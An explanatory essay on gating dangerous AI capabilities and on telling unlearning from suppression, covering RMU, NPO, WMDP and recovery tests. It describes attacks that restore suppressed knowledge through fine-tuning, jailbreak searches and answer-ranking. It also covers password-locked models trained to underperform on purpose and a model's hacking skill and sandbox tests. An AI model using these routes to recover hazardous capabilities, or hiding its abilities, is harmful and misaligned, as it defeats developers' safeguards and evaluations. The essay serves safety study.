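# Gating dangerous capabilities that cannot be trained out of a language model

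## Where dangerous capabilities come from and where a developer can act

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast amount of text and then produces text, including computer code. Companies build these models to help with medicine, engineering, research and office work. Some of what makes a model useful for those jobs also makes it useful to a person who wants to build a weapon or break into a computer network. A developer can try to remove the dangerous abilities from the model, or leave them in place and restrict access to them by screening requests, answers and users. The second approach is called gating, and the case for it starts from how models acquire their abilities.

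### How developers make a model

A language model contains a network of simple processing units. The model's weights are numbers that record the strength of each connection between units. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far off it was and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next attempt comes closer.

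Pretraining is the first and largest stage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, describes how developers gather and clean examples from across the internet, then run them through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A language model's task is always to predict what comes next in a text. Nobody specifies which facts or skills it should learn. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook or a program takes some knowledge of chemistry or programming, so the weights come to hold whatever knowledge and skills help with prediction.

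This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an automated signal rewards the better attempts. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from a program that checks whether a piece of mathematics or code is right. The model also learns to refuse requests during post-training. Fine-tuning in general means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. Anyone with the right access can do it, for good or bad purposes.

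Post-training has always added to the abilities a model gains in pretraining, as well as shaping its behavior. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

### Knowledge, capability and propensity

People often confuse a model's knowledge, capabilities and propensities. Knowledge is the facts stored in the model's weights. A capability is something the model can do when someone makes it try, whether or not it normally does so. A propensity is something it tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, distinguishes the last two in much the same way, separating the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them.

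In a virology laboratory, the steps of a protocol are knowledge, working out why the protocol failed is a capability, and declining to help with that troubleshooting is a propensity. People usually acquire the capability at the bench. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at such troubleshooting. The capability depends on knowledge but takes more than a list of facts, and those facts may look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the hypothetical case of a model that assists a harmful synthesis by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques, neither of which is a problem by itself.

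Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capability from propensity mathematically. They start from a standard formula in which the chance of success at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's capability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this formula, more capability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, so success is likely only when the propensity lies between the limits. Suppose a model has a liking for red and must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, even the slightest liking for red produces the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200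 instead, the model can have a fairly strong liking for red and still choose correctly. Its ability to compare two sums is the same in both cases. In tests on six model families, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did separately.

A model that has learned to refuse will fail a weapons chemistry exam just as thoroughly as one that does not know the subject, so the score alone cannot show whether the model lacks the dangerous ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on a distinction from cognitive science between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (how the capacity shows on one occasion). For example, a base model may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format and yet assign higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

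A change to a model suppresses a capability if the model stops showing it but someone can still recover it with little effort. The change removes the capability if recovering it would take about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Suppression and removal can look identical on an ordinary test.

### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Lists of dangerous capabilities vary. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Work on deliberate misuse concentrates on help with biological or chemical weapons and help with cyberattacks.

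A model is dangerous to the extent that it provides uplift, meaning that it helps a would-be attacker do more than they could with other available tools. The evidence on weapons is mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which models without safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and used weaker models than those now available. Even with good advice, a novice still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic both added safeguards to new models in 2025 when they could not rule out dangerous capability, though both said they lacked definitive evidence of it.

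Nearly all of these capabilities are dual use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Training data about pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that the same understanding could help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* describes how researchers used a drug discovery model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

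Dual use comes in degrees, as hacking shows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview sorts risky requests into three groups. The first includes requests such as developing a computer worm, for which Anthropic expects innocent uses to be very rare. The second includes writing an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in), which has some innocent uses but could do significant harm. The third includes looking for flaws in software, which defenders do routinely. A request to find the flaws in a particular program reads the same whether it comes from its maintainers or from someone planning to attack it.

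### A capability that nobody set out to train

Mythos Preview is also the clearest recent case of a dangerous capability that nobody set out to create. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own tests. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the testers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

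Some of the flaws were previously unknown. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The training data could not have described flaws that nobody had found, so finding them required a capability beyond reciting knowledge from that data.

Outside testers agree that the ability is real. The British government's AI Security Institute directed the model to attack vulnerable networks under controlled conditions, and it carried out multi-stage attacks. The research group Epoch AI judged the model a major advance in developing exploits, which is a separate skill from finding flaws. However, Anthropic's Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every successful run in its formal version relied on the same two flaws, although the model still beat its predecessors after the testers removed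 those two. Anthropic also reports that in other outside tests the model failed to break out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of a computer.

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. This is good evidence that the useful and dangerous skills have a common origin, but weaker evidence that they come from pretraining, which the account doesn't single out. Developers now also improve code and reasoning in post-training, using automatic checks on whether an answer is right, so some of the hacking ability may well come from there. Nobody outside Anthropic can determine this, because the company credits the model's overall jump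 in capability to research advances by its staff and keeps the details confidential.

### Five points where a developer can act

Between collecting the first document and answering a user's question, a developer has five places to intervene.

Developers can act earliest on the training data. Before pretraining begins, they can filter out documents on topics such as weapons production, in the hope that the capability never forms.

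The next stage is post-training, where a developer can teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which changes what the model tends to do. The developer can also attempt unlearning, which is post-training meant to delete chosen knowledge or skills while keeping the rest.

A developer can also publish the model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, or keep them private and guard them against theft. The developer cannot undo this release, and Anderljung and Hazell warn that publication makes it harder to stop users from removing safeguards or restoring capabilities that the developer took out. Some researchers try to make weights resistant to such tampering.

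Once a model is deployed, the developer can screen requests and outputs, usually with a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels each one as allowed or not. Developers use classifiers in large part to catch jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

Finally, a developer can vary access by user, for instance by verifying who users are and opening the riskier functions only to those with a good reason to use them.

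The controls on requests, outputs and users are gates, which restrict access to a capability from outside the model's training. They work only while the developer, or someone the developer trusts, is running the model, because anyone who has the weights can run it without them.

Like the list above, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, has five entries, but it includes testing before release instead of the weights. Testing helps a developer determine which safeguards are needed, but does not itself stop anyone from misusing the model. Developers combine several measures so that one can fail without disaster, a strategy that the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence-in-depth.

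Acting at any of the five points also restricts legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and argue that measures become blunter the closer they come to the capability itself. The five points seem to follow that pattern. Filtering pathogen biology out of the training data denies it to every vaccine researcher who uses the model, while a check on users denies it only to those who fail the check.

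### The argument for relying on gates

The case for putting the main weight on gates has five premises.

1. The dangerous capability grows from the same general pretraining as useful ones.
2. Post-training suppresses the capability and does not remove it.
3. Changing pretraining keeps out only what rests on separable knowledge, and a model can still use what someone puts in the prompt.
4. A deployed model must therefore be presumed to have the capability, so safety rests on gates.
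5. Gates can be made strong enough for the harm at stake.

In light of the Mythos Preview case, premise 1 should cover general post-training as well as pretraining. The argument still holds up well enough, because it depends on useful and dangerous abilities sharing a source, so that a developer cannot simply decline to train the dangerous ones.

Premises 2 and 3 rule out the two ways of making the model itself safe, and they are the parts of the argument most open to challenge. If unlearning removed dangerous capabilities, or if a developer could filter the data and lose little of value, gates would be a second line of defence and publishing the weights would be far less risky. "Separable" in premise 3 means that a developer can remove the knowledge without removing much else. The clause about the prompt covers both pasting in the missing facts and few-shot imitation, in which a model copies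 a pattern, style or task from a few examples without any change to its weights.

"Presumed" in premise 4 means that developers should treat a model that fails or refuses a dangerous task as able to do it until they have good evidence otherwise. That evidence might be easy to get for a small model with little skill in anything, and the premise does not imply that every model can help to build a weapon.

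The other four premises don't support premise 5, which is also a matter of degree. A gate that stops 99 attempts in 100 would work very well against fraudulent emails but might be useless against a pandemic pathogen, because a patient attacker needs to get through only once. Someone could accept premises 1 to 4 and reject premise 5 for the worst harms, but would then have to conclude that developers should withhold some models from the public or not build them.

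## How to tell removal from suppression

Premise 2 is that post-training suppresses a dangerous capability rather than removing it. Testing this requires exact definitions of "suppress" and "remove", and a better way to tell them apart than an exam score.

### The model that never saw the material

The natural standard for removal is a model retrained from scratch on the same data minus the dangerous material. If unlearning worked perfectly, nobody could tell the altered model from the retrained one. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often call such retraining the "gold standard". Developers rarely have a retrained model to compare with. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), one training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and unlearning is meant to avoid that expense.

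Anyone who did pay to retrain the model would still have to decide which data to leave out. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two aims that are usually both called unlearning. "Untraining" aims at the model that would have resulted if a chosen set of examples had been left out of the training data. "Unlearning", in their stricter sense, aims at the model that would have resulted if every example showing the unwanted behaviour had been left out. If a developer drops 50 papers on growing a pathogen and 500 others stay in, the retrained model may still be able to explain how to grow it. Dangerous capabilities therefore call for the stricter aim, though Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice nobody may be able to specify the full set of examples. Bogen and colleagues give an example from image generation,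 in which a model trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw him because he appeared in people's personal photographs.

Retraining doesn't produce a single fixed target either. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, repeatedly retrained small models on identical data and found measurable differences between the results. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each. The resulting loss of mathematical ability varied by more than 20% depending on the order. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that two models trained in different orders drift apart exponentially as unlearning continues, so they cannot both stay close to the same retrained model. The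 proof covers only methods that use just the material to be forgotten, but most practical methods for large models roughly fit that description.

### Removal as a cost of recovery

Even if a developer had the ideal model, one that never learned the dangerous capability, training the original to behave exactly like it might not remove the capability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable on both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A fresh network trained to copy the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had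 therefore retained something that didn't show in its outputs.

This is why removal is defined by the effort needed to recover the capability rather than by the model's behaviour. Let C_altered be the least effort that restores the capability in the altered model to its old level, and let C_new be the least effort that brings a model that never had the capability to that same level. The ratio r = C_altered / C_new is close to 1 for removal and close to 0 for suppression. Effort can be measured in examples, training steps, computing time or money, as long as both quantities use the same unit. If ten examples restore a capability that would take ten thousand to teach from scratch, r is 0.001 and the change is clearly suppression.

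The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes one such measure, the Anamnesis Index. It compares how many passes through the forgotten data each model needs before its accuracy comes within a set margin of the original model's. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 indicates leftover information.

The ratio has no threshold that separates suppression from removal, so removal is a matter of degree. An r of 0.5 would mean that an attacker saves half the work, which may or may not be tolerable. Estimates of r also tend to make removal look more complete than it is, because testers who choose poor training settings will overestimate how hard recovery is.

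### Proud and Fram's condition

A developer could push r up to 1 by wrecking the model altogether. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, therefore combine resistance to recovery with a limit on damage. An edit succeeds if it meets both of these requirements:

ΔU(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε

max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ, over all a in A(B) and all f in F

The first line concerns the abilities that the developer wants to keep. The weights are θ₀ before the edit and θ after it. ΔU is the resulting loss in useful abilities, and ε is the largest loss the developer will accept. For instance, when Proud and Fram tried to remove skill in the programming language Perl, they allowed success rates in Python and Bash to fall by less than 10 percentage points each.

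The second line concerns the target. An attack a, such as a fine-tuning run, turns the edited weights θ into a(θ), and A(B) is the set of attacks that fit within the attacker's budget B. F is the set of question formats, and M_f is the model's score on the target when the tester uses format f. "Cast" rounds the weights to the precision at which people will run the model. The formula includes this step because rounding can erase very small changes, so a test at higher precision may measure a model that nobody uses. "Max" takes the highest score across these attacks and formats, and τ is the highest score the developer will tolerate.

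Suppose τ is 30% on a four-option virology test, where guessing gives 25%. The edited model scores 26% before any attack and 29% after fine-tuning within the budget, but 64% when the testers also reword the questions. Only the 64% counts under the condition, and the edit fails because that score is above τ.

The condition doesn't compare the edited model with one that never had the capability, so what passing shows depends heavily on B. With a budget of ten examples, a model could pass even if eleven would restore the capability completely. With a budget just below C_new, passing would amount to removal as defined above. Because testers can't try every attack, they can show that an edit fails but can only gain confidence that it succeeds. None of the existing methods that Proud and Fram tried met their requirements.

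### A test with independent facts

Both the ratio and the choice of B depend on C_new, which is hard to find without a model that never had the capability. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) offers a way around this problem for facts.

One definition of removal is based on information. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has really removed this fact, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from chance variation in training, from what they would have been had the answer been 1949. Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights after it. Removal requires I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could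 practically guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone to guess one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts, set T.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, set V, which the fine-tuning left out.

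Fine-tuning on T can't teach the model the facts in V, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold answers. If accuracy on V recovers, the answers must still have been in the weights.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. Suppose V has 100 four-option questions. The original model gets 80 right after fine-tuning. The unlearned model gets 30 right at first and 72 after fine-tuning, so the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. But a model never trained on the facts would get about 25 right by guessing, which gives a rate of 31%. If we subtract those 25 from both scores, the attack recovered (72 − 25)/(80 − 25), or about 85%, of the knowledge.

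Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for T and 157 for V, mostly with Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The facts included the dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions on biological and cyber risks. They tested three unlearning methods, each tuned so that other abilities fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but fine-tuned and tested on multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed by blocking one wording. For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88%. This rate is relative to the accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning, which is a fairer baseline than the one given in the abstract, the accuracy before unlearning. When they strengthened one method on the dates until accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, the attack still recovered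 much of what the model was meant to forget.

The test works only if the facts in T and V are independent. If T gave the date of a treaty's signing and V asked when it came into force a month later, fine-tuning on T would teach the model the answer, and the test would show a false recovery. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this objection to fine-tuning tests in general, that they put new information into the model. Deeb and Roger filtered the biology and cybersecurity questions for overlap and kept only 785 of 3,260. They also invented a set of names and birth years. A model that had never seen these reached at most 31.2% on V after fine-tuning on T, not far above guessing.

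The invented birth years, which Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning, gave a different result from the rest. Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Guessing gives at least 25%, so those methods seem to have removed most of the information. The test can therefore indicate removal. Facts added late, by fine-tuning, also appear easier to remove than facts from pretraining, although this evidence comes from only one dataset.

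The test doesn't work for skills. Deeb and Roger point out that the ability to write code, for example, is hard to split into independent pieces. The test could also miss facts that a method had hidden separately, each in its own part of the network. Deeb and Roger built a model meant to hide some birthdays and keep others. The attack raised accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%, but they are unsure how far this result applies to more natural cases.

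### Hard cases

Removal is easy to tell from suppression when a model refuses to answer. Refusal is a propensity, and if a little fine-tuning makes the model answer correctly, r is close to 0.

Nonsense output is easier to mistake for removal. Some unlearning methods cause it by scrambling a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. A model that had never studied virology would make plausible mistakes, so nonsense is, if anything, a sign of interference. Similarly, Yang and Yeung found that training a model away from the right answers made the target facts far less probable than they were in the retrained model, a larger drop than ignorance alone would cause. Deeb and Roger's attack also restored accuracy in models that had been scrambled.

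A model may also recognise a correct answer that it cannot produce, as Proud and Fram saw in several experiments. Their condition counts this as failure because F includes formats that show the model the answer and ask whether it is correct. That seems right where an attacker can list candidate answers, perhaps with a weaker model's help, but it is probably too strict for a long laboratory procedure, where nobody could list the possibilities.

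Deduction is harder to classify. A model may lose the fact that Ana is Ben's grandmother but still know that Ana is Carla's mother and that Carla is Ben's mother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this superficial unlearning, and reserves "deep unlearning" for cases where the target fact can't be deduced from the facts that remain. Yet a model retrained without the sentence about Ana and Ben would deduce the relationship just as easily, so r would be 1. The two measures disagree because they use different baselines, as Triantafillou and colleagues' S and S_full do. For a dangerous capability, the baseline should leave out the supporting facts too, but those may be ordinary chemistry that the developer wants to keep. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as working backwards from a target to find which supporting facts to remove. Even perfect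 removal wouldn't stop a user from putting the missing facts in the prompt, which *UnUnlearning* (2024) gives as a reason why filters remain necessary after exact removal.

The clearest case of suppression is a model that has been deliberately locked. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a secret password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Without the password, the models tested as weak at programming or math. The capability was present by construction, so any failure to elicit it was due to the elicitation method.

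Fine-tuning recovered the hidden performance with very little data. On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it without the password. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one carries less information. Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked others as well. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models from the start of training, and these took two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still not much. They warn that capabilities hidden in other ways may be harder to recover than deliberately locked ones.

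A password lock that resisted fine-tuning would be far more troubling, because testers without the password would find the capability hard to recover and report that it had been removed, while anyone with the password could use it without effort. The "least effort" in the definition of r therefore has to mean the effort required of the best-informed attacker, and testers may not know what that attacker knows.

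### Whether "removed" means anything

The distinction between removal and suppression holds even though anyone with enough data and computing power can teach a model anything. Proud and Fram accept that no change to the weights makes recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a model from scratch. But the definition only requires recovery to be difficult, and a capability that returns after one demonstration is much easier to recover than one that needs a new course of training.

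Fine-tuning can sometimes bring back forgotten content without teaching it again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that this happened after fine-tuning on harmless text whose sentences were structured like the forgotten ones. The harmless text didn't supply the missing answers, so the model must already have had them.

The objection does show that removal and safety are different things. C_new is the cost of teaching one capability to a model already competent at everything else, which may be far less than the cost of training a whole model. If that cost is a few thousand dollars, an attacker with the weights can add the capability back for that amount even after perfect removal. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may also require less than removal. Where attackers can send prompts but can't touch the weights, suppression that survived every jailbreak would be enough, though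 Deeb and Roger add that such robustness is hard to measure and that testers tend to overestimate it.

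## Unlearning methods and what their benchmark scores show

Unlearning starts from a trained model and two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the developer wants the model to lose, such as papers on growing pathogens. The retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Most methods fine-tune the model to minimise a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

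A loss is a number that training reduces. L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and L_retain is low when it still does well on the retain set. The factor λ sets how much L_retain counts, and θ stands for the model's weights.

The methods differ mainly in L_forget. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve of them into three families. The first lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, the second scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic, and the third trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. The third is close to ordinary refusal training, and researchers have used it less than the other two.

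### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to the text it is learning from. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, in the hope of undoing what the model learned there. If π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x, the loss is:

L_GA(θ) = average of log π_θ(y|x) over the forget set

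The loss is logarithmic, so it has no lower limit. Cutting an answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, the model briefly became more like one that had never seen the forget set, then diverged from it. Its general usefulness quickly dropped to zero, and it began to write gibberish.

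Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse ones, which are the answers to forget:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β), where r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Here π_ref is the probability that the original model gave to the same answer, and β is a positive constant. As r falls towards zero, the loss approaches its lower bound of zero. Each example's gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, this multiplier is 1 at the start, about 0.18 once the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and about 0.02 once it has fallen to a hundredth. Examples that the model has already stopped producing therefore have almost no further effect. If β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO is nearly the same as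 gradient ascent.

NPO was a real improvement on earlier methods. On TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors, those methods struggled to make a model forget 10% of the authors without ruining it. With NPO, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results for 50%. However, probabilities must add up to one, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely. In their July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that some of the probability goes to paraphrases of the forgotten text. A model may therefore stop producing a dangerous sentence but still give the same information in other words.

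### How RMU works

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the model's answers and works on its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as the model reads a text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it for hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model. Choose one layer, ℓ, and draw a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout.
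2. Feed a passage from the forget set to the model being edited. For each token t (a word or piece of a word), measure how far the activations at layer ℓ are from c · u, where c is a constant that makes the target vector long. The average squared distance is L_forget = ‖M_updated(t) − c · u‖².
3. Feed a harmless passage to both copies and measure how far apart their activations are at the same layer. The average squared distance is L_retain = ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖².
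4. Adjust the weights to reduce L_forget + α · L_retain, where α sets the balance. Change only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ.
5. Repeat, alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

After enough training steps, passages about anthrax and passages about smallpox produce roughly the same large, meaningless vector at layer ℓ. The later layers receive little usable information, so the model answers badly. On harmless text, the activations stay close to their original values, so the rest of the network behaves normally.

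Li and colleagues took the biology forget set from research papers and the cybersecurity set from GitHub. They used Wikipedia text for the retain set. They had also prepared retain sets on harmless biology and computing, but RMU worked better with text on quite different subjects, because training on related material taught the model some of the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

### The WMDP benchmark and its first results

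The benchmark in this section is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

The questions are proxies because a public exam on how to build a weapon would help people build one. Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads to the hazardous information, is closely related to it or forms part of it. For example, the benchmark covers research on making existing pathogens more dangerous, which someone would need to understand before designing a new virus. The experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

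The first results for RMU looked very good. Guessing gives 25% on WMDP, and MMLU is a broad exam in academic subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

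No earlier method in the comparison came close. The most effective one on biology lowered Zephyr-7B's score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the model's MMLU score by seven points. The models tested date from around the end of 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, but the comparison established the standard test, and many later papers report the same two measures.

Average MMLU scores did not reveal a sharp drop in accuracy on virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the targets. Vaccine researchers and network defenders need knowledge of these subjects. Accuracy on college biology and college computer science held up. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

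"The WMDP Benchmark" also tested whether the unlearned model retained hidden knowledge. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from its activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The search covered one question per subject and assumed an attacker who could send prompts but not change the weights. The paper concedes that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it," since it changes only three layers.

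### What a low score leaves open

A score near 25% on WMDP doesn't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or merely fails to use it. Because the test is multiple-choice, it also doesn't show what the model would write in a free-form answer.

Fan and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying twelve unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and giving it two tests. In the multiple-choice test, they took the option the model scored highest as its answer. In the open test, the model wrote its own answer, and they measured whether that answer agreed with what the model had said before unlearning. They put a few sample answers in the prompt so that a model wouldn't fail just for using the wrong format.

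The two tests often gave different results. Models treated with RMU and with NPO could have the same multiple-choice score but write very different answers. In one example, both picked a wrong option, which counts as success on the benchmark, but both wrote nonsense when asked for a free-form answer. As explained in the previous section, nonsense suggests interference more than a lack of knowledge.

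Multiple-choice tests also made the side effects look smaller than they were. The NPO model did about as well as the RMU model on exams such as MMLU, but much worse at following instructions and at solving mathematics problems in writing. NPO had damaged the model's ability to produce text, which multiple-choice exams hardly measure. Methods that teach the model to decline looked weak on multiple choice, where the model can't decline, but the best of them left instruction-following and mathematics almost untouched.

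The test format therefore distorts the comparison in both directions, and which method looks best depends on the format used. Averaged over both kinds of test, RMU and related methods best balanced forgetting and usefulness. This is a fair reason to prefer RMU among the available methods, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone.

### Facts that a model can still recognise

The most thorough recent tests are Proud and Fram's, from November 2026. To avoid handling dangerous material, they tried to remove harmless knowledge and skills: facts about geography, films and fiction, and the ability to program in Perl. Most of the work used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and they edited no larger models.

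Proud and Fram had trained two copies of the model to refuse geography questions and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker removed the refusal. Both edited copies refused all 159 test questions, such as one asking for the capital of Canada. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest candidates (Toronto, Vancouver, Ottawa), asked the edited copies whether each candidate was correct, and took the one for which "yes" was most likely. When the candidates included the right answer, the edited copies chose it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

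This shows that the facts had survived, but not that an attacker would have gained much. Over all 159 questions, the procedure was right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's own majority answer was right 85.2% of the time. The small model would probably be less useful on its own for dangerous knowledge that weaker models lack, but it would also suggest the right answer less often.

RMU, which is meant to remove knowledge and not just block answers, also left the facts in place. Of the 24 versions of the edit, the deepest lowered the model's accuracy at ranking possible completions to between 47% and 60%. With yes-or-no questions, those same models identified the true answer for every fact tested. All 24 versions also damaged other abilities beyond the limits that Proud and Fram had set.

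A third experiment tested models on film directors. After an attack removed their refusals, the models named the correct director less often than undefended models did, but they still ranked the correct director first among four options in at least 94% of cases. The experiment gave weaker evidence because the experimenters had chosen attacks partly for keeping recognition high, and they measured naming and recognition on different films.

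### A skill that collapses all at once

Unlearning fails differently for skills than for facts. Proud and Fram asked the model to write Perl programs, ran them, and counted how many passed their tests. They did the same for Python and Bash, which the model was supposed to keep.

Applying RMU to all 36 layers made Perl performance decline slowly for hundreds of training steps and then collapse. In one run measured at close intervals, the share of problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% between steps 367 and 373. Another method, RepNoise, which pushes activations towards random noise, caused a sharp drop within a single step in all eight runs, and further training damaged Bash performance beyond the allowed limit.

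Developers have very little room to stop unlearning after the target skill is gone but before related skills are damaged. The usual warning sign is a fall in the probability the model assigns to correct Perl code, which takes less compute to measure than running programs. It doesn't help much, because the same fall went with very different losses of working skill. At the chosen threshold, models edited with RepNoise had lost 76% to 93% of their Perl ability, while models edited with NPO had lost only 8% to 15%. When Proud and Fram tried to stop all-layer RMU at the right moment on fresh runs, three of the five runs damaged Bash before they reached the Perl target. Even with Bash added to the retain set, all five further runs damaged Bash first.

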